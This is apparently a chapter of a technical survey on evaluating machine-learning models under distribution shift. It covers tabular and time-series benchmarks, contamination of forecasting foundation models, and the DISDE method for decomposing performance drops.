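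Fewer of the splits resemble a real change in where or when someone uses a model. The split that tests on new schools is a clear case, and the three regional splits are similar. The loan task could represent a lender that starts to accept riskier applicants, but the risk estimate already predicts whether people will repay, so this split almost guarantees a large change in P(Y). None of the fifteen splits tests a model on later years, although several of the sources would allow it. The election surveys go back to 1948, and TableShift's data from one of the health surveys run from 1999 to 2017.

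Most of the tasks also hold out one domain or one fixed set of domains. This makes the gap less certain than it looks. If accuracy varies between domains with a standard deviation of σ, and the designer tests a model with accuracy p on n rows from D held-out domains, the standard error of its accuracy on new domains is roughly

√(σ²/D + p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8 and 100,000 rows, the second term alone would give an error of 0.13 points. But if accuracy typically varies by 2 points between regions and the designer holds out a single region, the total error is about 2 points no matter how many rows that region has. TableShift's standard error of 0.2 points for the income task applies only to New England, because a single region isn't enough to estimate how much accuracy varies between regions. BeyondArena handles this better by dividing the groups into three parts and holding out each part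 in turn for testing.

### The effect of selecting by shift gap

Like WILDS, TableShift includes only tasks with a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, so it leaves out cases where shift is harmless. Gardner and colleagues first split the sepsis data by hospital, which is probably the split most hospitals would care about. Tuned ordinary models showed no gap, so the researchers split the data by length of stay instead. The hospital split usefully suggests that two hospitals could share a sepsis model, but this finding appears only in the dataset description, not among the fifteen results.

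For the readmission task, Gardner and colleagues tried holding out various of the dataset's 21 admission sources before settling on the emergency room. They don't give a reason for their choice, but a designer who tries many splits and needs a gap in accuracy will tend to end up with a difficult split. Accuracy fell on all fifteen tasks, although the rule would also have admitted tasks on which it rose. The median drop of 5 points is therefore not an estimate of how much a typical shift lowers accuracy.

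The rule also seems to have been applied loosely in one case, voting, where the gap is 2.58 points with a standard error of 1.6 points. That is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

Choosing tasks because they show a gap distorts comparisons between methods less. Gardner and colleagues chose tasks on which ordinary tuned models had a gap, so the choice should if anything favour specialised methods, which may do badly on different tasks. A designer could keep a set of difficult tasks for such comparisons and still publish the gap for every split tried, including those near zero. Readers could then see both how the methods compare and how often the splits produced a substantial gap.

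### Reserving test sets and tuning the models

To measure the shift gap between hospitals A and B, a designer has to set aside some of A's patients as well as all of B's. TableShift has a validation set and a test set in each domain, and it uses the same rows and preprocessing for every model. BeyondArena reserves no in-distribution test set for its grouped and temporal tasks, so it can show which model does best on new groups but not how much accuracy that model lost on them.

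The ID test set should differ from the training data in the same ways as the OOD test set, apart from the shift under study. Otherwise the gap between the two scores includes the effects of other differences. In the tutoring data, for example, each row is one answer by one student, and no student at the ten held-out schools appears in the training data. If the ID test set consists of random answers from the other schools, most of its students will also have answers in the training data, and the gap of 34 points will combine the effect of a new school with that of new students. Assigning all of a student's answers to either the training set or the ID test set would separate the two effects. Likewise, in the comparison of A with B, the ID test patients should have no stays in the training data.

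A designer then has to split the training data again, because choosing a model's settings requires validation rows. *Beyond IID* matches this inner split to the outer one. It normally divides the training data into eight parts and validates on each in turn. The parts are random rows for a random task, whole groups for a grouped task and periods of time for a temporal task. When there are fewer than 500 training rows, it uses five parts and repeats the procedure five times, because settings can easily do well by luck in a single round on so little data.

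For the grouped and temporal tasks, the researchers also tried random inner splits. The model ranking stayed the same (τ = 1.00), but the matched splits gave better test results on average. The inner split therefore seems to matter less than the outer one for comparing models, though it matters for getting the best model for a particular job. This does not necessarily conflict with Cai and Ye's finding that random validation rows can help under temporal shift, because their baseline validated only on the latest period before the test, while BeyondArena validates on every period in turn.

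TableShift tunes each model for accuracy on in-distribution (ID) validation data. This follows the rule against using information from the target, but it selects settings that suit the training domains. When a task has many training domains, a designer could hold out one or two for validation without using the test domain. This would be easy in the readmission task, which has twenty training sources of admission.

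### What TableShift found

Gardner and colleagues compared nineteen methods and gave each 100 tuning trials per task. The methods were three kinds of boosted trees, six ordinary neural networks, and ten methods designed for shift, such as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), CORAL and invariant risk minimisation. Six domain generalisation methods and one version of DRO could run only on the ten tasks with several training domains. No method consistently beat the boosted trees.

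Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. However, some tasks are harder than others both in and out of distribution, which produces a correlation even if the choice of model doesn't matter. A more useful comparison averages each method's accuracy over the tasks first. In his dissertation, *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data*, Gardner (2024) reports correlations of 0.96 for the ten tasks with several training domains and 0.83 for the other five. Methods that did well on familiar data therefore tended to do well on new domains too. With only nineteen methods, a few poor ones can raise such a correlation considerably, so it is more useful for avoiding a bad model than for choosing between two good ones.

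Several specialised methods had smaller gaps because they lost ID accuracy, not because they gained OOD accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model is correct for 85% of patients at hospital A and 78% at hospital B, while a robust model is correct for 80% and 77%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 3, but the robust model is less accurate at both hospitals. A benchmark that ranked methods by their gap alone would still put the robust model first.

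The size of the gap had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in P(Y). The four tasks on which P(Y) changed most (school exercises, home-equity loans, public insurance and college graduation) also have the four largest gaps. ID accuracy and the change in P(Y) together explained about 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The paper gives this R² as both 0.993 and 0.996, and Gardner repeats both numbers in the dissertation, so it is unclear which is correct, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

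The close fit can overstate the evidence, because every method tested on a task faces the same change in P(Y). The comparison therefore has only fifteen different values of that change, and four of them account for most of the pattern. Part of the relationship may also be arithmetic. If 14% of A's patients and 22% of B's return within thirty days, a model that predicts no readmission for everyone is right 86% of the time at A and 78% at B. Its gap is −8 points even though it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. Methods designed for changes in P(Y) did not remove the gaps and often lowered accuracy both in and out of distribution, which is another reason to doubt that the tasks contain pure label shift.

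Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that covariate shift, more than concept shift, may drive the part of the gap that label shift and ID accuracy don't explain. The support for this is weak because their measures of covariate shift and concept shift had a correlation of 0.99 across the tasks, so they could hardly separate the effects of the two.

The fifteen tasks are also not independent, because four use the American Community Survey, two share a health survey, and two share an intensive-care database. For two of the census tasks, income and public insurance, Gardner and colleagues took their rules for selecting people from Folktables, a set of census prediction tasks that Ding, Hardt and colleagues published in 2021 to replace the widely used Adult income dataset. A method's advantage on census data therefore counts four times in TableShift's averages, and WhyShift uses census data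 as well. Averaging the gaps within each source first raises the mean gap from 8.4 to 10.2 points, because three of the four census gaps are small.

### What BeyondArena found

BeyondArena compares eleven models, which cost about $50,000 and took about sixteen years of computing time across many machines. A reduced version, with fewer splits of each dataset, needs about a fifth of that. The researchers tried 25 settings for each traditional model and combined the results into an ensemble. They ran the tabular foundation models without tuning. They combined scores across datasets using Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate who will win, and fixed the rating of untuned XGBoost at 1,000.

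| Model | Type | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,283 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1,224 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,212 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,208 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1,205 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,188 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,138 |

Model performance varied widely between kinds of data, which the overall ranking does not show. Foundation models were significantly better than all other models on half of the datasets and matched the best of those on another 20%. They did best on small tables and random splits, but usually did worse than tuned neural networks and boosted trees on data that was large, temporal or grouped.

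Those categories overlap, as 12 of the 21 temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows. *Beyond IID* therefore estimates the effect of each property on the rank of the best foundation model among 28 entries, holding the other properties constant. Having more than 100,000 rows worsened the rank by 8.0 places, and a grouped split worsened it by 5.9. A temporal split changed it by only 0.2 places, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the large datasets were excluded, a grouped split still worsened the rank by 5.6 places.

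This is fairly good evidence that foundation models had trouble with grouped tasks, but distribution shift may not be the only reason. In some of the 18 grouped datasets, a whole group shares one target, so a model has to combine information from many rows, which would be difficult even without a shift. Preprocessing also hurt TabPFN-2.6, which improved substantially when the researchers turned off their special treatment of groups. They conclude that the benchmark underrates the model. A fairer test would try both treatments during tuning, as they recommend for future work.

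## Building the test when the data are ordered in time

Three prediction tasks use data ordered in time, and each needs its own kind of test. Hospital A can use dated records to predict which patients will return, brain recordings to identify sleep stages, and past arrival counts to forecast next week's arrivals.

| Task | Domain | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting on dated rows | A period, such as a year | Rows, features or outcomes from after the cut-off date in the training data |
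| Classifying series from new sources | A source, such as a person or a machine | Pieces of one person's recording in both the training and test sets |
| Forecasting a series | A later period, or a kind of series that is new to the model | Later values of the test series, or of related series, in the training data |

When rows are dated, a benchmark can leak outcomes that weren't yet known when the model would have been trained. Suppose A trains a model on 31 December 2021 to predict whether patients return within thirty days. A doesn't yet know the outcome for many patients who left in December, so a benchmark that trains on every stay up to that date uses outcomes that A would have learned as late as 30 January. Leaving out stays that ended after 1 December fixes this.

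When splitting data for classification, the source of a row usually matters more than its date. An eight-hour sleep recording cut into thirty-second pieces gives 960 rows from one person, so it needs a grouped split. Forecasting is different because the model has to be given a series' past to predict its future.

### Fixed cut-offs, moving cut-offs and rolling origins

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, define two tests for dated rows. Eval-Fix uses a single cut-off. The tester trains a model on everything up to that date and scores it in each later period. If R_t is the accuracy in period t and there are n test periods, the results are

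Avg = (1/n) Σ_t R_t and Worst = min_t R_t.

Eval-Stream moves the cut-off forward one period at a time. At each step, the tester updates the model and scores it on each of the next K periods. The tester then averages all of these scores. For the worst case, the tester averages only the lowest score from each step.

Suppose A's readmission model had the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

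| Training data up to the end of | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83% | 80% | | |
| 2021 | | 82% | 80% | 75% |
| 2022 | | | 82% | 79% |

Eval-Fix with a cut-off at the end of 2021 uses only the middle row, so the average is 79% and the worst score is 75%. This shows how a model's performance changes over time if nobody retrains it. Eval-Stream with K = 2 uses the first two scores in each row, which gives an average of 81% and a worst-case figure of 79.7%. This shows how well A would do with yearly retraining. A method that learns quickly from recent data could do well on Eval-Stream and badly on Eval-Fix.

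Rolling-origin evaluation applies a similar idea to forecasting. The origin is the last moment whose value the model may see. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, a benchmark built on activity at the software platform GitHub, forecast daily series one week at a time. With their settings, a test on A's daily arrivals would run like this:

1. On 4 January 2026, the model receives up to 512 days of past counts and forecasts 5 to 11 January.
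2. Once the week is over, the tester compares the seven forecasts with the real counts.
3. The origin moves to 11 January. The model now receives the real counts for the first week as well and forecasts 12 to 18 January.
4. The tester repeats this to the end of the test period and combines the errors.

The model can stay fixed throughout, since only its input has to change. Moving the origin by exactly one forecast length each time avoids counting any day twice. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, so a test period of L values and a forecast length of H give ⌊L/H⌋ forecasts per series. For example, a year of daily data and a one-week forecast length give 52 forecasts.

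Many tests of pretrained forecasting models use only one forecast origin per series, according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025). Such tests cover many series but can't show whether a model would have done as well a month later.

### Wild-Time and what it found

Wild-Time has five datasets and six tasks. One passage of the paper still counts seven datasets, but its abstract, conclusion and results agree on five. Like WILDS and TableShift, Wild-Time includes only datasets with a clear drop in performance. Yao and colleagues also required the drop to be gradual, so the benchmark can't show how well models cope with a sudden break. Under Eval-Fix, ordinary training gave these results:

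| Task | ID | OOD | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | −18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | −4.0 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | −11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | −18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | −9.0 |
| Field of a research preprint, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | −7.8 |

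The average change is −11.5 points, or about 15% of the ID score. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which these results don't support.

Yao and colleagues compared thirteen methods: ordinary training, four that keep updating a model as new data arrive, five that aim for features or predictions that stay stable across domains, two that pretrain on images without labels, and one that averages a network's weights over training. Some methods need domain labels, so the researchers treated overlapping windows of time as domains. For example, ten years of data and a three-year window give eight domains. No method was consistently better than ordinary training.

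The two hospital tasks are the closest to tabular data, since their inputs are lists of diagnosis and treatment codes from the intensive-care database MIMIC-IV. The methods that beat ordinary training on one task did worse than it on the other. The four updating methods scored between 62.2% and 66.4% on readmission, compared with 61.3% for ordinary training, but their AUC on deaths was only 62 to 63, compared with 72.9. CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO scored 56% to 57% on readmission but had an AUC of 76 to 78 on deaths. The best method therefore seems to depend on the target, even when the patients and years are the same.

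But these differences are uncertain, because the scores from ordinary training had a standard deviation across repeated runs of 3.5 points on readmission and 9.0 on deaths. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV also gives the year of admission only to within three years, which leaves two test periods, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. The "worst" score is the lower of the two. Later benchmarks such as TabReD and BeyondArena contain many more dated tables.

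### WOODS and shifts between sources

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built *WOODS*, a benchmark of three synthetic and seven real time-series datasets. They distinguish source domains, in which a whole series belongs to one domain, from time domains, in which the domain can change partway through a series. For a smartwatch model, the source changes when a new person puts on the watch, and the domain changes over time when the owner starts to work at night.

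| Real dataset | Task | Domains | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Sleep stages from brain recordings | 5 machines | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| SEDFx | Sleep stages from brain recordings | 4 age groups | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| PCL | Imagined movements from brain recordings | 3 research groups | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| LSA64 | Words from videos of sign language | 5 sets of signers | 86.6% | 53.4% |
| HHAR | Physical activity from motion sensors | 5 devices | 93.4% | 84.4% |
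| IEMOCAP | Emotions in conversation | 11 changes of emotion | 69.1% | 57.7% |
| AusElec | Forecasting electricity use | 13 months and holidays | error of 232 | error of 397 |

The first five datasets have source domains, and their tests hold out a whole source. The last two have time domains, all of which occur in training, so their tests measure performance on rare situations (subpopulation shift).

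Each synthetic dataset deliberately includes a feature that predicts the label well in the training domains but is misleading in the test domain. In one dataset, each signal combines a slow wave and a fast wave. The fast wave matches the label 75% of the time in every domain, while the slow wave matches it 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The other two datasets use short videos of coloured digits, and colour is the misleading feature. The reliability of colour varies between videos in one dataset and between frames of the same video in the other.

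Gagnon-Audet and colleagues compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for distribution shift. They adapted the methods to time series by averaging each method's loss and penalty over the labelled time steps. When they chose settings by performance on the training domains, all nine methods scored about 10% on the synthetic tests. This is expected, because the slow wave is the better clue in training. When they chose settings using the test domain, which breaks the usual rule, invariant risk minimisation reached 58.8% on the wave dataset and a related method, VREx, reached 63.7%, compared with 12.1% for ordinary training.

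On the five real datasets with source domains, however, those two methods did worse than ordinary training, averaging 62.6% and 59.6% compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. The best method, IB-ERM, averaged 67.6%. Success on the synthetic series was therefore a poor guide to success on real ones. Five of the eight methods could not run on the electricity data without major changes, and the best of the other three reduced the error only from 397 to 394.

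WOODS is a better source on classification than on forecasting, since only one of its seven real datasets is for forecasting and three are brain recordings. It also predates today's pretrained forecasters. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues wrote that large pretrained models for time series did not exist.

### Why real shifts over time are scarce

Ten years of hourly data contain about 87,700 values, but far fewer independent pieces of information. If consecutive hours have a correlation of ρ = 0.95 and the dependence fades steadily with distance, n values are worth about

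n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. Here that is about 2,250.

There are even fewer shifts. Suppose hospital A merged with a clinic in 2017, went through the pandemic in 2020 and opened a new emergency department in 2023. The 87,700 values then contain three large breaks. If a model's error rose by 5%, 12% and 25% after them, the average rise is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from −11% to 39%. The interval includes zero, so the test can't establish that breaks tend to harm the model. Recording arrivals every minute would give sixty times as many values but wouldn't narrow the interval.

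Adding more hospitals helps less than it seems to, because one event can affect them all. If m hospitals' changes in error have an average correlation of r, they are worth about

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent hospitals. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred hospitals hit by the same pandemic are worth about two. A designer can't rerun history to get a second pandemic either, which is one reason to generate synthetic series.

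Regular seasonal changes can also look like shifts. The difference between January and July may be a shift for a model trained only on winter data, but not for one trained on several earlier years. In the weather table from *Shifts*, the final test covers months that are missing from the training data, so part of the gap may come from a season the model wasn't trained on. In AusElec, by contrast, the domains are months and holidays that recur every year, so it measures how well a model learns the rarer parts of the calendar, not how it performs under new conditions.

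To distinguish distribution shift from ordinary seasonal variation, a designer can compare the test period with the same season in earlier years and check whether it differs from them by more than they usually differ from each other. This works well for daily and weekly cycles, which repeat thousands and hundreds of times in ten years, but less well for the yearly cycle, which repeats only ten times. Qiao and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing test periods that cover complete seasonal cycles.

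A later period can also be easier to predict, as may have happened with TabReD's loan data. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes models that imitate climate simulations, trained on 1850–2014 and tested on 2015–2023. For temperature, ClimaX's error rose by 4.8% and 2.6% on data from two simulators, but other models had lower relative errors in the later years. A designer can separate the effect of the shift from such differences in difficulty by training a second model on part of the later period, much as Koh and colleagues trained models on the worst-served groups in the police data.

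Even when a test contains breaks, an average over all forecast origins can hide large errors around them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three pretrained models on traffic speeds. The average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but reached 11 when traffic was changing between free-flowing and congested. During these changes, the models' 90% prediction intervals contained the true speed as little as 55% of the time. Traffic flows freely in most hours, so those hours dominate the average. A benchmark for shift should separately report results for the forecasts made around each break.

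### When a pretrained model may have seen the test

A time-series foundation model is a network pretrained on many series that can forecast a new one without further training. Its developers usually take training data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such models and found 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never been part of any model's training data. The rest can't be used to compare all 22 models fairly. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) also notes that standard benchmarks appear verbatim in public pretraining collections. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same dataset can have different names in different collections. One set of electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third.

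Meyer and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage. In direct leakage, the training data include the test series. In indirect leakage, they include a related series from the same period as the test, so the model has in effect been trained on part of the future. For example, training a model on the German stock index through the crash of 2020 gives it information about the American index in those months.

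Several experiments have measured the effects. In one by Rodrigo and Ortiz, described by Meyer and colleagues, a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without training on them. Its average error was 439 when the training data for buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, and 248 when they continued through it. Indirect leakage alone thus reduced the error by 43%, though the case was unusually favourable because almost all the training series resembled the metro's.

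Meyer and colleagues then tested a case in which the related series were a smaller share of the training data. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index in 2020. Extending the data for the seven indices from the end of 2019 to the end of 2020 reduced the average error up to 1 May from 217 to 190, and made no difference after that. The extended version did better in eight of ten runs, but the runs differed only in their random starting points and settings, so all ten reflect the effect of the same crash.

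Meyer and colleagues examine direct leakage using results from GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark whose creators retrained the model Moirai without the benchmark's data. The original version, which had seen some of the data, had a percentage error 8 points lower on short forecasts, 15 points lower on medium ones and 29 points lower on long ones. These averages are not fully reliable, because six of the 36 pairs of scores behind them appear twice under different datasets, which suggests a copying error. The two versions' training data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

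In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) found a much smaller effect in Chronos, Amazon's family of forecasting models. The Chronos training files contain daily rainfall from some American gauges but not from neighbouring gauges in the same network. Yang and colleagues compared 299 periods from the gauges in the files, which they checked value by value, with 300 periods from the neighbouring gauges. All the periods were from 2010 to 2014. For each one, the model received 512 days of rainfall and forecast the next 64.

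Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had seen in training than on those it had not. After adjustment for how hard each period was to forecast, the data are consistent with an advantage from having seen a gauge of at most about 5% of the model's loss, or up to 5.7% when nearby gauges, which record the same storms, count as a single unit. Yang and colleagues note that the study would have reliably detected only an effect of 11.5% or more. The comparison also doesn't measure most indirect leakage, because both groups of gauges benefited from it. Rainfall at the unseen gauges had a median correlation of 0.63 with rainfall at a nearby gauge in the training files.

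A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues planted copies of rainfall records in new training data for six models from four families. They needed between 8 and 80 exposures to detect that a model had memorised an exact copy, except in Moirai, where they detected nothing after 320. They estimate that Chronos was exposed to each day of the rainfall records about once in its original training, and almost never to a whole test period in one piece. Google's TimesFM also responded clearly to near-copies and to mixtures of a planted record with other series, so indirect leakage is a greater concern for that model.

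Across these experiments, the effect of leakage ranged from undetectable to more than 40%, depending on the model, the data and the form of leakage, so no standard correction could make a contaminated score usable. Detecting contamination from a model's errors is also unreliable. *TSFMAudit* (2026) points out that a low error is weak evidence of contamination, because a smooth or strongly seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. On the rain gauges, four detection scores based on the model's loss did no better than chance (AUC of 0.48 to 0.50), although all four could identify exact copies that a model had seen 320 times.

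### How current forecasting benchmarks respond

One way to reduce leakage is to test on data that earlier benchmarks have rarely or never used. Qiao and colleagues assembled 50 such datasets and defined 98 forecasting tasks on them. Direct leakage is therefore unlikely for existing models, but the data come from the past, so a model may still have trained on related series from the same period. Once public, the datasets can also enter later models' training data. GIFT-Eval instead supplies a training collection of about 230 billion values that excludes its test data, but this helps only if developers agree to train on nothing else.

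A stricter response is to test only on data recorded after every model's release. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared thirteen forecasting methods, six of them pretrained, on seven groups of series, using data from 1 January 2026 onwards. Pretrained models won in five groups: three of Wikipedia page views, one of weather and one of air quality. On Danish electricity data, a classical method called Theta ranked first but was statistically tied with the pretrained models. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from repeating old values.

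All of these results come from a single forecast origin, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge. The choice of date matters more for the hourly series, whose forecasts cover only 48 hours. The electricity result covers 1 and 2 January 2026, a public holiday and the day after, so it may not hold for an ordinary week.

Testing on later dates also doesn't ensure that the subject area is new to the model. Most of TimesFM's training data consist of Wikipedia page views. When both were tested on the same series, TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos models on page views but only 0.09 places better on everything else. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks need to hold out subject areas as well as dates, which requires developers to disclose their training data. Familiarity with page views helps someone who wants to forecast them, but it makes the model look better than it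 would be at forecasting hospital arrivals.

Comparing a model's scores on data from before and after its release doesn't show how much it gained from leakage, because the two periods can differ in difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall in 2010–2014 at the same kind of gauge. The difference was about twice as large as the one between seen and unseen gauges.

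A live benchmark accepts only forecasts made before the outcomes exist. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) explains how this differs from a test on data recorded after the models' release. Its main forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity cover hours after the release, but the researchers made them after the outcomes were known. The models could not have trained on those hours, but a researcher running such a test could still adjust the settings after seeing the results. The researchers therefore also log forecasts that a scheduled program makes a few hours after midnight, when most of the 96 hours being forecast are still to come.

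*TS-Arena* (2025) applies this rule to 186 energy series. In one of its daily rounds on electricity load, participants receive the latest 1,000 values at 08:00 UTC and have until 08:14 to submit forecasts for the next day. The platform rejects late submissions and scores the rest when the real values arrive. Its published results for 2025, which cover more than 5,000 rounds, are a reconstruction and not live forecasts, although each model takes part only from its release date. Chronos-2 came first with an Elo rating of 1,289, followed by TiRex with 1,270. The best simple method, which repeats the last season's values, had 922.

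Seasonal differences are a problem again here because the models entered at different times. Chronos-2 joined in mid-October and TiRex at the end of May, so their average errors cover different months. TiRex has the lower average error, but that may be only because its months were easier. The Elo ratings are fairer because they compare two models only on rounds that both entered, and the difference between the ratings of Chronos-2 and TiRex is well within the margin of error.

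*Impermanent* also scores forecasts as outcomes arrive. In results up to 12 February 2026, Garza and colleagues found that the four pretrained models ranked above seven simpler methods, but only five weekly rounds of its daily forecasts were complete by then. TS-Arena has far more rounds, all from one industry in one year. These are enough to rank models precisely on ordinary days, but they include few independent breaks, and a live benchmark can't add more breaks until they happen.

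## Finding out whether the inputs or the relationship changed

Once a designer has a split with a shift gap, they next have to find out what kind of shift produced it, because the remedies differ. If hospital A's model does worse at hospital B because B has more elderly patients, A may be able to improve the model by giving its own elderly patients more weight in training. If patients at B have different outcomes from patients at A with the same records, the outcomes in A's data are wrong for B, and somebody has to collect new data.

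### Dividing the drop into three parts

An analyst can compare the relationship between inputs and target at two hospitals only for the kinds of patient that both hospitals treat. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, built a method on this fact and named it DISDE, for distribution shift decomposition. Let p(x) and q(x) be the distributions of the inputs in the training domain P and the target domain Q. DISDE compares the two domains on a shared distribution S,

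s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high where x is common in both domains and zero where either domain lacks it. Write R_P(x) for the model's average loss on training-domain cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) for its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. The change in loss from P to Q is the sum of three parts, where E_S means an average over the shared distribution.

| Part | Definition | When it is large |
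|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | The target has more of the cases that were already difficult in training |
| Changed relationship | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | The model does worse on the same inputs |
| Unfamiliar cases | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training |

Suppose that a model has these error rates for young and old people:

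| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the target data | 20% | 80% |
| Error in the training domain | 10% | 40% |
| Error in the target domain | 20% | 40% |

For both groups, pq/(p + q) is 0.8 × 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16, so the shared distribution is half young and half old. The calculation then goes from the training error to the target error in three steps:

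1. The training error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. With the same error rates but equal numbers of young and old people, it would be 25%. Harder familiar cases therefore add 9 points.
2. With equal numbers and the target's error rates, the error is 30%. The changed relationship adds 5 points.
3. With the target's own mix of ages, the error is 36%. Unfamiliar cases add 6 points.

Changes in the inputs account for 15 points of the 20-point rise, and the change in the relationship accounts for the other 5. Cai and colleagues advise against reading much into the division between the two input parts, because it is somewhat arbitrary.

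The size of the relationship part also depends on which population one chooses to average over. In the example, the relationship has changed only for young people, whose error rises by 10 points. The average rise is 8 points over the training population, 2 over the target population and 5 over the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues tried other formulas for the shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little, but benchmark designers should still report which population they used.

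DISDE measures changes in loss, so it can miss a change in the relationship that makes some predictions worse and others better. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) offers a measure of the change itself.

### Estimating the parts from data

With two age groups, an analyst can simply count people. A real table has too many combinations of values for that, so DISDE uses a domain classifier, which is an ordinary model that predicts which domain a row came from:

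1. Pool the inputs from both domains, without the outcomes, and train the domain classifier on them.
2. Weight each training-domain row by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target row by its probability of coming from the training domain. Rows that the classifier can't place get more weight than rows that obviously belong to their own domain.
3. Calculate the weighted average loss in each domain. These averages estimate E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
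4. Subtract to get the three parts.

In the example, with equally large samples, a young person in the training data gets a weight of 0.2 and an old person 0.8, which turns the 80/20 mix into 50/50. If the samples differ in size, the weight for a training-domain row becomes

π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)),

where π is the classifier's probability that the row came from the target and α is the target's share of the pooled rows. For a target row, 1 − π replaces π in the numerator. The losses should come from rows that the model did not train on. The method needs labelled target rows, but only enough to measure the loss.

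Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on the task of predicting from census data whether a person has a job. They created the main shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Training data → target | Harder familiar cases | Changed relationship | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, without the education column | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people aged up to 25 → everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
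| Too many people aged up to 25 → everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The figures are percentage points, with standard errors between about 0.3 and 1 point. DISDE attributed most of each drop to the intended kind of shift, and the matching remedies improved accuracy. Restoring the education column raised it from 61% to 70% in Maryland. Training on people of all ages raised it from 66% to 73% in the second case, and reweighting the existing rows raised it from 69% to 80% in the third.

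The parts are only a rough guide to the remedy, though. In the slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong recommends reweighting for harder familiar cases and new data for unfamiliar ones. In the third example, unfamiliar cases were the largest part, yet reweighting was enough because the training data contained some older people.

DISDE can also show why a method for handling shift fails. Cai and colleagues used it on satellite images to compare an ordinary network with DANN, which trains a network to produce internal features that look alike in both domains. The ordinary network lost 7.4 points to changes in its features and none to changes in the relationship between features and label. DANN lost only 1.7 points to changes in its features but 5.3 to changes in the relationship, so its total loss was almost the same. CORAL has a similar aim and may fail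 on tables for a similar reason, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it to break down the performance gaps of tabular models, and *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026) applies it to survey answers generated by language models.

### WhyShift

Liu and colleagues used DISDE to label the shifts in WhyShift. Three of its five datasets come from the American census and concern income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of traffic accidents and the length of taxi rides. The researchers compared 22 methods, with 200 settings of each for every pair of source and target, and trained more than 86,000 configurations in all. These are the seven pairs they chose as illustrations:

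| Task | Source → target | Drop (points) | Share from changed relationship | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
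| Public insurance | New York in 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The drop and its breakdown are for the best XGBoost model. R² measures how closely source and target accuracy follow a straight line across all methods and settings.

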